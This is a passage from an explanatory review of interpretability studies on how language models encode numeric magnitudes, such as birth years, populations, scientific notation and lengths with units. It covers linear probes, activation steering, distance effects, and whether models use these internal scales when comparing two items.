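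How well a probe works also depends on the type of text it was trained on. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on arithmetic prompts worked much worse on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. A probe's success on artificial prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how the model represents numbers elsewhere.

Cacioli measured the distances between hidden states for different numbers instead of reading the numbers' values from those states. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was clearest, the ratio between two numbers explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while their difference explained 14% to 32%. This resembles the logarithmic number line that psychologists infer from people's response times, but those layers are not the ones that most affect comparisons.

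Durations and lengths had no such common scale across units. The hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were distinct, and those for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for unequal quantities in the same unit. This fits the finding by Sasaki and colleagues that models compare measurements using separate cues from the number and the unit. A model might have separate scales for seconds and minutes but no single scale for time.

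### 5.7 × 10² or 580?

Yuchi and colleagues found the clearest contrast between hidden states and answers when they had models compare numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits, and used 8,000 pairs to train probes, 1,600 to choose between the probes and 1,600 for the final test. They tested seven open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

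Linear probes recovered the sizes of the numbers well on these artificial prompts. The best probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of about 2.3%, and a single probe worked for both notations. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error was about 19%, and the correlation between the estimated and true logarithms was 0.71. The researchers suggest that the numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent differently.

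Even on the artificial prompts, a probe trained on one notation worked poorly on the other. A probe trained on ordinary notation explained 56% of the variation in size when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary notation. A shared direction for size must exist, because a probe trained on both notations explained over 99.8%. But training on only one notation won't necessarily pick out that direction if others fit the training data just as well.

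The researchers also trained probes to identify the larger number from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of these order probes and of the models' own answers. The models answered first after seeing one worked example, and again after two kinds of fine-tuning (additional training that changes the model).

| Model | Answers, one example | Order probe | Answers, fine-tuned | Answers, fine-tuned with probe |
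|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |

GPT-4.1, a much stronger model whose hidden states are not public, answered 94.2% correctly after one example.

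### The order is more than two readings

The order probe was more accurate than comparing the two sizes read by the other probes, and the difference mattered most when the numbers were close. Comparing the two readings became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. The order probe also did worse on close pairs, but generally less so, and for four of the seven models it was much more accurate.

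This is evidence that the model's hidden states contain the result of a comparison, and not just the two sizes. But a linear probe can also do the comparison itself. If both sizes are present at the end of the prompt, the probe can subtract one from the other by giving positive weights to one and negative weights to the other.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe to read the ratio of the two numbers from the same hidden state, which helps to check this. Like the order probe, it did better than comparing separate readings of the two numbers. For three models it did about as well as the order probe, so subtraction could explain those models' results. For the other four, the order probe was much better on close pairs, which suggests that these models had already computed which number was larger.

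The size of the order probe's advantage is uncertain because two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. If errors follow a bell curve, comparing two readings with a median error of 2.3% should correctly order numbers that differ by 7% about 93% of the time, yet the paper reports chance accuracy for such pairs. The size probes in the comparison test were probably less precise than Mistral's best one, which would make the order probe's advantage look larger.

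It is also unclear what the models compared. The exponents and leading digits of two numbers are enough to order them, and Mistral seems to add numbers digit by digit. The order signal could therefore be more accurate than the readable magnitudes because it comes from digits, not from a more precise magnitude. Rivers and backlog items have no digits to compare, so the result may not apply to them.

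### Why the answers were so much worse

Part of the gap between the order probes and the models' answers comes from a difference in training. The probes were trained on 8,000 labeled pairs, while the models were given one worked example. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, the models answered correctly 91.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% for the probes. Fine-tuning can't explain the original probe result, because the probes recovered the order from the models before they were fine-tuned.

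Some of the models mostly copied the example. Llama-2-7B chose the second number when the example's correct answer came second, and the first when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. All the models improved when given up to five examples, but the small ones still scored at about chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. The difficulty came from comparing numbers in different notations, since the models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation.

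For the last column of the table, the researchers trained the order probe and the model together, and rewarded the model when the probe could read the order from its hidden states. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became slightly worse. The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers.

The result supports this for knowledge of the numbers' order but not of their sizes. When the researchers instead rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read each number's size, the answers did not improve. The researchers suggest the readable sizes were already accurate enough. It may also be that the models don't use these sizes to decide which number is larger.

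Yuchi and colleagues note that they didn't change any hidden states while a model was answering, so they can't tell which information it used. They also note that their test was narrow, since most of the evidence comes from artificial prompts with a single template, none of the exponents were negative, and the numbers had no units.

### The same number in different tasks

A probe trained on pointwise prompts could fail on pairwise ones even if the model represents the magnitude in both. Hu and colleagues studied how hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 change with the task. They gave BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5 sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic, order and properties such as being odd.

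In the math version of Qwen2.5, the directions in which the hidden states varied most during one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another task. The share was larger for closely related tasks, at 36% to 42% between naming the number before a given number and naming the number after it.

The arrangement of the numbers changed much less. After the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled one set of hidden states to match another, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. They also looked for pairs of directions along which two tasks' hidden states rise and fall together, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs of tasks.

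The low mismatch is better evidence of a shared arrangement than the high correlations are. With only nine numbers and five sentences per task, a method that searches for the best-matching directions can find high correlations by chance, and the researchers don't report a comparison with shuffled data for this measure.

Size also had its own direction, at 88.8° to the direction for whether a number is odd or even. That is almost a right angle, so moving along one direction hardly changes the position along the other. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8° to the size direction, which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

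This means a model might order items the same way in pairwise and direct numeric questions but represent that order along different directions. A fair test would therefore train a probe on the prompts it is meant to explain, or check that a probe trained on other prompts transfers to them. But Hu's study used single digits, which models encounter constantly, and didn't test whether models order rivers or people consistently across tasks.

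### Birth years and populations

A model asked for Karl Popper's birth year has to supply 1902 itself, because the name doesn't contain it. Heinzerling and Inui studied how models do this for six properties, including birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the hidden state at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then trained a probe to predict the model's answer from this state, whether or not that answer was correct.

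The researchers used partial least squares regression, which looks for a few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the answers. Seven of a possible 5,120 directions explained 91% of the variation in birth years. The probes explained at least 79% of the variation in every property except elevation, where they explained 43%. They failed when the researchers shuffled the answers.

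The researchers then shifted the hidden states by different amounts along one direction at a time and asked the question again. The table shows how the model's stated birth year for Karl Popper changed with shifts along the direction that had the most regular effect. It gives each shift as a fraction of the largest one.

| Shift | Stated birth year |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
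| +0.3 | 1929 |
| +0.5 | 1964 |
| +1.0 | 2012 |

Shifting the model's hidden states further along the top birth-year direction generally made it give later birth years. The Spearman correlation between shift size and the year given averaged 0.84 across 100 people who were not in the training data. This is much stronger evidence of an internal magnitude than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the model's numeric estimate depends on a graded quantity in its hidden states.

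The effect was less orderly for population, with a correlation of 0.65. For Zittau, a German town whose population the model estimated at 40,000, positive shifts produced answers as high as 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. These are roughly the populations of China and the world, which probably occur often in the training text. Shifting along the direction seems to raise the answer, but not by any fixed number of people.

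Shifts also affected properties that the researchers hadn't targeted. Moving along a birth-year direction changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be a sensible adjustment, since people born later usually die later, but the average effect across untargeted properties was also large, at 0.58 compared with 0.85 for targeted ones. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.53 for untargeted properties and 0.65 for targeted ones. The researchers suggest that some directions may encode something like "small to large" in general, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question.

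The prompts put the question before the name, so the model had already read "In what year was" when it reached "Popper". It may have computed a birth year only because the question required one, and might not do so when the same name appears in another kind of question. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model uses these directions to decide which of two people was born earlier.

### Hidden states and written estimates

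Hidden states can also contain more detail than the number a model writes. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained linear probes to predict statistics about companies, US counties and other places. They tested each county probe on US states left out of its training data.

For common statistics such as population, the models' written answers were at least as good as the probes' estimates. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages seriously behind on payments, the probes were much more accurate. Across the county and company statistics, the probes' Spearman correlations with the true values were on average 0.16 higher than those of the written answers for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Unlike the probes' estimates, the written answers often clustered on a few values, as chatbot ratings do.

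If a model could use this extra detail when comparing two counties, its comparisons would be more accurate than its written estimates. But the probe may have combined information in a way that the model doesn't. For instance, if the hidden states reflect how poor a county is, a probe can learn from its training data that poorer counties have more late payments, even if the model holds no magnitude for late payments.

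The probes had some success even when the prompt contained only the name of a county or company. For companies, they did about as well as when the prompt asked for the statistic, but for counties they did worse. Some useful information is therefore present without a question, and asking one often lets the probes read more of it.

At the end of a numeric prompt, the hidden states also contain information about the coming answer. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), models continued series of numbers, and probes could recover the rough size of a model's next number, and often more precise information, before it wrote any digits. This is evidence that the model forms a numeric estimate before writing it, but not that it would form one for each item in a comparison.

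### Quantities that people judge

None of these studies probes a judged quantity such as story points, and no published study appears to have trained a probe on them. Linear probes can often decode the quality of chatbot answers, but the closest work on effort is about problem difficulty.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 model variants to estimate problem difficulty. For a set of competition math problems, the best probe's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on how often people solved each problem. By the formula used earlier for story points, this would mean about 85% of pairs were in the right order. For programming problems, the best correlation was 0.81.

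The result may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the best of many layers and positions using the same data on which they reported the result. But simple features of the text don't seem to explain it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a later study of the math problems, found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and reports that probes beat predictions based on word frequencies or length. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe's estimates were still related to difficulty after controlling for length and topic. These checks don't rule out the possibility that models recognize well-known competition problems.

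The probes tracked human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. Lugoloobi and Russell's best correlation was 0.58 on a set of school math problems whose scores came from models' success rates. The problems also differed, which may explain part of the gap. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found a similar gap using the same problems for both kinds of difficulty, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 for a model's own success rate.

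Unlike story points, these difficulty scores measure how people did on the problems. A probe for story points would have to work on projects outside its training data to show that it detects effort rather than the habits of particular teams.

Lugoloobi and Russell also shifted the hidden states of a small math model in the "easy" direction. Its answers became shorter and more accurate, partly because it no longer repeated itself until it ran out of space. This shows that the direction affects how the model solves problems, but they didn't ask the model to rate how difficult the problems were, so the result doesn't show whether the direction affects its numeric estimates.

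*Don't Ask* (2026) does make that connection for ratings that models give of themselves, such as their wellbeing during a conversation. It trained a probe for each concept and shifted the model's hidden states along the probe's direction. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. A rating with no recorded value can therefore depend on a graded internal quantity, as a stated birth year does. However, these models were rating themselves rather than an item in the prompt.

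## Whether comparative answers are computed from those magnitudes

Shifting Llama 2's hidden states along one direction changes the birth year it gives for Karl Popper, but the model might not use that direction when asked whether Popper was born before someone else. It could use another cue, such as which name sounds more old-fashioned.

A distance effect in a model's answers is one sign that its comparisons use internal magnitudes. Changing a hidden state during a comparison is a stronger test.

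### Distance effects for known facts

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, looked for distance effects in 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used five quantities: the populations of countries, US states and cities, the body mass of animals, and the surface area of countries. For each quantity they ranked 11 items by size and analyzed questions about pairs from the middle seven, which are one to six places apart. For country population, the middle seven were Singapore, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Spain, Germany and Mexico. They aimed for a ratio of about 1.6 between neighbors, and therefore about 18 between Singapore and Mexico.

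The researchers asked whether a statement such as "Mexico > Spain" was true or false, and explained in the prompt that > meant "has a larger population". They asked about every pair in both orders and read each answer directly from the next-token probabilities, so no written reasoning could come before the answer.

Accuracy was higher at six places apart than at one in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and quantity. The pattern is common enough across models and quantities that chance is a poor explanation, but each combination is weak evidence on its own. Seven items contain only one pair that is six places apart, so even with two sets of items, a model answered only four questions at that distance, compared with 24 about neighbors. All 22 models also saw the same pairs, so one unusually easy pair could help all of them. The effect is unsurprising for Qwen3-32B, because the researchers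 spaced the items so that this model would be close to guessing on neighbors and nearly perfect at six places.

The effect is consistent with an internal scale, but it could also come from cues such as fame. The two states furthest apart in population in the main set were Oklahoma and Florida, and Florida probably also appears more often in training text.

### Relations stated in the prompt

The same models showed the opposite pattern when the prompt supplied the facts. Russin and colleagues arranged 11 first names in an arbitrary order of height and gave the models ten statements in scrambled order, each comparing two neighbors, such as "Bob > Mike". Comparing two people four places apart therefore meant combining four statements. In 15 of the 22 models, accuracy was lower for people six places apart than for people one place apart.

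If a model had turned the statements into a scale of heights before answering, distant pairs should have been easier. They were harder, and Russin and colleagues take this as a sign of step-by-step inference, in which a model follows the statements from one person to the next and each extra link is another chance to make a mistake.

The reversed effect alone doesn't establish that, because the prompt states the order of every neighboring pair. A model that looked up those statements and guessed on all other pairs would also do worse on pairs six places apart than on neighboring pairs, without making any inferences.

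The experiments with written reasoning are better evidence of a chain. The researchers let the models write up to 1,024 tokens and measured how many they needed to reach 90% of their best accuracy. For the invented heights, this number tended to rise with distance in 18 of the 19 models for which they could estimate it. For known facts, it was lower for items six places apart than for neighbors in 61 of 75 combinations. Forty people showed a similar contrast in response times. They took about 5 seconds to compare neighbors and 15 seconds to compare the most distant pair when they had just been shown the relations, but 2 or 3 seconds at any distance when they had learned the order beforehand.

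The researchers also put the two sources of information in conflict by giving the models statements that reversed the real order, such as "Oklahoma > Alabama" for population, and telling them to use only those statements. Without written reasoning, accuracy was higher for statements in the real order than for reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations. What a model has learned about population can therefore affect its comparisons even when it is instructed to ignore that knowledge. With 1,024 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on the reversed statements rose by at least 10 percentage points in 89 combinations.

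### "Three dozen" or "twenty-eight"?

A model can also have an orderly internal scale and still compare quantities badly. Cacioli found a logarithmic arrangement of numbers in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested whether the models' answers reflected it. The main task asked which of two expressions represents a larger quantity, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". In the 1,500 pairs, the larger quantity was 1.05 to 3 times the smaller.

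Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% at the smallest ratio between the quantities to 89.2% at the largest, and Qwen's also depended on the ratio. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time overall, but its accuracy tracked the absolute difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. The three models therefore differed more in how they compared quantities than in how they arranged them internally.

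Llama's improvement is too small for noisy magnitudes to explain all of its errors. On a logarithmic scale, the gap for a ratio of 3 is more than 22 times as wide as the gap for a ratio of 1.05. In Thurstone's model, someone who is right 75% of the time at the narrow gap should almost never be wrong at the wide one, but Llama was still wrong 11% of the time. It may have misread some of the expressions, or answered some questions by position. If it answered 22% of pairs by position, got half of those wrong, and got every other pair right, its accuracy would be 89%.

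Mistral's results on ordinary digits look like a clear case of a model having a magnitude but not using it. On questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, Mistral scored exactly 50.0% over the whole set because it chose by position, while Llama and Qwen scored 99.9%. Cacioli concludes that Mistral never learned in training a working way to compare numbers using its magnitudes.

Other results in the same paper contradict this conclusion. In a separate test that also used digits, Llama and Mistral both scored above 97%. Mistral also scored 74.8% on the harder expressions, which would be unlikely without some ability to compare. The wording of the prompt probably caused the failure. Cacioli's original prompts for the main task, which didn't label the options A and B, had also produced 50% accuracy and answers that depended on the options' position. A model can therefore fail to use a magnitude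 under one prompt and perhaps use it under another.

Llama and Mistral also scored between 47% and 50% on durations and distances, although their hidden states arranged these logarithmically too. Those questions often mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but didn't.

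Cacioli then shifted the hidden states along a direction associated with size while the models compared expressions. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. In the later layer where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, it had barely more effect than a random shift. The model may therefore not use its most orderly scale to make comparisons. But many other directions would have fitted Cacioli's 26 numbers equally well, and a better-chosen one might have had more effect in that layer.

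### Changing a birth year during a comparison

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* tests more directly whether a model computes comparisons from stored values. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B about 5,000 people and places from Wikidata, and kept only those whose birth year, death year or latitude it gave correctly. They then paired these in yes-or-no questions, such as whether one footballer was born before another.

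Llama often got these comparisons wrong even though it knew both values. For birth years, it was right 75.6% of the time with the best of ten wordings, "Was X born prior to Y?", but only 50.0% with "Was X born first compared to Y?" Accuracy with the best wording was 74.8% for death years and 56.0% for latitudes. Comparing the model's own numeric estimates would have given the right answer for essentially every pair, because the researchers had removed every item whose value the model got wrong. The estimates would be less accurate on a normal sample. But the model's knowledge was the same for every wording, so the 25.6-point difference must come from how it used that knowledge or gave its answer.

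The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each name in the comparison prompts. Five directions explained more than 80% of the variation in each of the three properties. Llama's hidden state therefore contains information about each person's birth year during a comparison, even though the answer isn't a year. The probes were trained on comparisons that Llama had answered correctly, so the information may be less clear when it answers wrongly.

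To find out whether the model uses this information, they changed the second person's hidden state h at one layer:

h ← h + α v / ‖v‖

Here v is the most predictive of the five directions, ‖v‖ is its length and α sets the size of the shift. If the question is whether Cristiano Ronaldo (born in 1985) was born before Lionel Messi (born in 1987), making the model's internal value for Messi's birth year much earlier should change the answer from yes to no, while making it later should leave the answer unchanged.

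For birth and death years, pushing along v changed many more answers than pushing in a random direction. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers, which suggests that later layers no longer depended on the birth year at that position. For latitude, v did little better than the random direction, but Llama's accuracy on latitudes was already close to chance. The paper shows the shares of changed answers only in charts.

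The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect comparisons, but weaker evidence that they act as birth years. The researchers counted every changed answer, whether or not the new birth year implied that change. A push that merely disrupted the model's representation of the second person would also have changed answers. The random pushes only partly rule this out, because a random direction may have little to do with how the model represents people. The researchers also didn't check how much the results depend on α.

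The birth-year test gave similar results when repeated on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's results are hard to interpret because its accuracy on the comparisons ranged from 3.8% to 58.1% depending on the wording. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so for the lowest scores the model must often have replied in some other form or strongly favored the wrong answer.

### Removing the scale from Qwen3-32B

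Russin and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and checked whether reversing the internal order reversed the answers. They found the direction in the model's hidden states that best tracked the population rank of familiar countries, cities or states. They then erased the information along this direction at every layer, wherever an item's name appeared.

Erasing this direction made the model's direct comparisons less accurate, while erasing a random direction had little effect. For US states, where results are reported by distance, erasing it also largely removed the distance effect. This is better evidence for an internal scale than the distance effect alone, because it connects that effect to a specific direction in the hidden states. When the model reasoned in writing about relations given in the prompt, its accuracy stayed about the same, so it didn't need the direction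 to follow a chain of statements.

If the model compared states only by their positions along this direction, reversing it should have reversed the model's choices, so a model that was right 80% of the time would be right only 20% of the time. The choices did reverse in small networks that the researchers had trained from scratch to order a single set of items. But in Qwen3-32B, reversing the direction didn't push accuracy below chance, and replacing the order of the states with a random one moved the model's answers only slightly toward the new order.

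The direction therefore affects Qwen3-32B's comparisons but doesn't determine them. The model may store population in more than one form, or combine it with other information about each state. The direction could also partly track fame.

### 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Measurements with units are a clearer example of how a model could compare two items without first working out the full magnitude of each. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person might convert both to meters and see that 1.10 is less than 1.20. The models that Sasaki and colleagues tested seem instead to compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the results.

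The true order depends on both. Using base-10 logarithms, so that 1 stands for a factor of ten, the difference between two lengths is

(log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit)

A positive total means that the first length is greater. Here are three examples.

| Comparison | Number difference | Unit difference | Total | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
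| 130 cm or 1.2 m | +2.03 | −2 | +0.03 | 130 cm |
| 3 m or 2 cm | +0.18 | +2 | +2.18 | 3 m |

Suppose a model notices only which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 3 m and 2 cm, both cues point to 3 m. In each of the other two comparisons, the first length has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so the model will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on metric and imperial lengths and weights. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They trained linear models to predict these preferences from different features of the question. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In close pairs, the two lengths differ by less than a factor of about 1.6.

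| Features used for prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| True difference between the lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The low figures for close pairs are weaker evidence against a common scale than they seem, because the researchers trained each linear model on all pairs, most of which are much further apart, and then tested it on the close ones. Suppose a language model always preferred the longer length, and by the same amount however small the gap. If the gaps in the linear model's training data ranged evenly up to a factor of a million, the true difference would explain only about 5% of the language model's preferences on close pairs, even though every answer was correct. This is because the linear model would predict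 strong preferences only for large gaps.

The 0.76 result is more convincing because the model's preferences followed the two cues even on pairs where the cues usually conflict. Some of this agreement is consistent with correct comparison, since the larger number is the right answer when two lengths have the same unit. The number seems to have had more influence than the unit. Features based on the number difference alone explained 34% of the variation on close pairs, while those based on the unit difference alone did worse than always predicting the average preference.

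The two cues explained 64% to 76% of the variation on close pairs in four of the five sets of measurements. They failed on lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, where their R² was −0.06. A meter is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little in such cases. Features that also captured roughly how much the numbers and units differed raised R² to 0.30, and the full set of cues raised it to 0.64. The model must therefore use more than two yes-or-no cues, at least for these lengths.

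Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons of 5.7 × 10² with 580 pose a similar problem, because the power of ten works much like a unit. They note that a later layer could in principle learn to extract the overall size that their probes found, but the models' poor answers suggest that later layers often don't.

### Changing the difference instead of the values

Sasaki and colleagues then changed the hidden states to see which quantities the model uses. They searched for one part of the hidden state that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference, and replaced each with the corresponding part from a different question.

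For example, the model might be comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. The researchers could replace the number difference with the one from a question with the numbers 3 and 900 (−2.48), and the unit difference with the one from a question comparing kilometers with meters (+3). The total would change from −0.04 to +0.52, so the model should now choose 110 cm.

Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the layer. The researchers balanced the tests so that the predicted answer changed in half of them, which makes chance 50%. The intervention worked best at the end of the second unit, the first point at which the model has all the information needed to answer.

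Replacing the two lengths' values on a common scale also worked better than chance, but at every layer reported it worked less well than replacing the differences. The same ranking held for most layers in the other models tested, and for all five sets of measurements in Qwen3-4B-Base. The search used 20,000 examples to find parts of the hidden state that steered the answer, so some success was likely. The advantage of replacing the differences over replacing the common-scale values is more meaningful, because both searches used the same amount of the hidden state.

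This doesn't show that the model uses only crude cues. The intervention used the full sizes of the differences, and their sum is the true difference between the lengths. The two methods are just different ways to group the same four terms:

(2.04 − 0.08) + (−2 − 0) = (2.04 − 2) − (0.08 + 0)

The left side compares the numbers and the units separately, then adds the results. The right side first finds each length, then compares the two. Both give −0.04, so a model could use the method on the left and be perfectly accurate. The intervention suggests that the model groups the terms as on the left, and the errors on close pairs suggest that it does so imprecisely.

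The test may also have missed fully computed magnitudes at other positions in the prompt. A model could work out the first length as soon as it has read the first unit, but the comparison with the common scale used only the hidden state at the end of the second unit. By then, the model may already have begun to compare the two lengths. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

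Written reasoning can change how a model compares values. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it put both values on a common scale by converting 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm in its written reasoning, and then correctly chose 46.431 mm.

### Whole values and partial cues

The results for birth years and measurements can both be right. A model has to recall a birth year, and may recall it as a single quantity. A measurement comes in two visible parts, which the model can compare without combining them. In both cases the hidden states contain graded information that affects the choice, but this information closely resembles a finished magnitude for each item only in the birth-year results.

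Rivers are more like birth years, because a model may have learned a length for each one. Backlog items are more like measurements, because their text contains many partial signs of effort, such as how many parts of a program a task affects. A model could compare two tasks sign by sign without estimating the total effort for either, but none of these experiments tested backlog items. Even for rivers, the order in which they are presented and their fame influence comparisons, which suggests that the stored length is only one input.

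The causal tests also used only small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests required an immediate answer. Researchers outside the leading companies can't run such tests on those companies' strongest models.

The experiments also don't establish whether models use the same magnitude for numeric estimates and comparisons. The work on Karl Popper's birth year used directions found with numeric questions to change numeric answers in Llama 2, while *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* used directions found with comparisons to change comparisons in newer models. A direct test would shift one person's hidden state by the same amount in both kinds of prompt. If both use the same magnitude, a shift that changes the stated birth year from 1902 to 1929 should also reverse comparisons with people born between those years and leave other comparisons unchanged.
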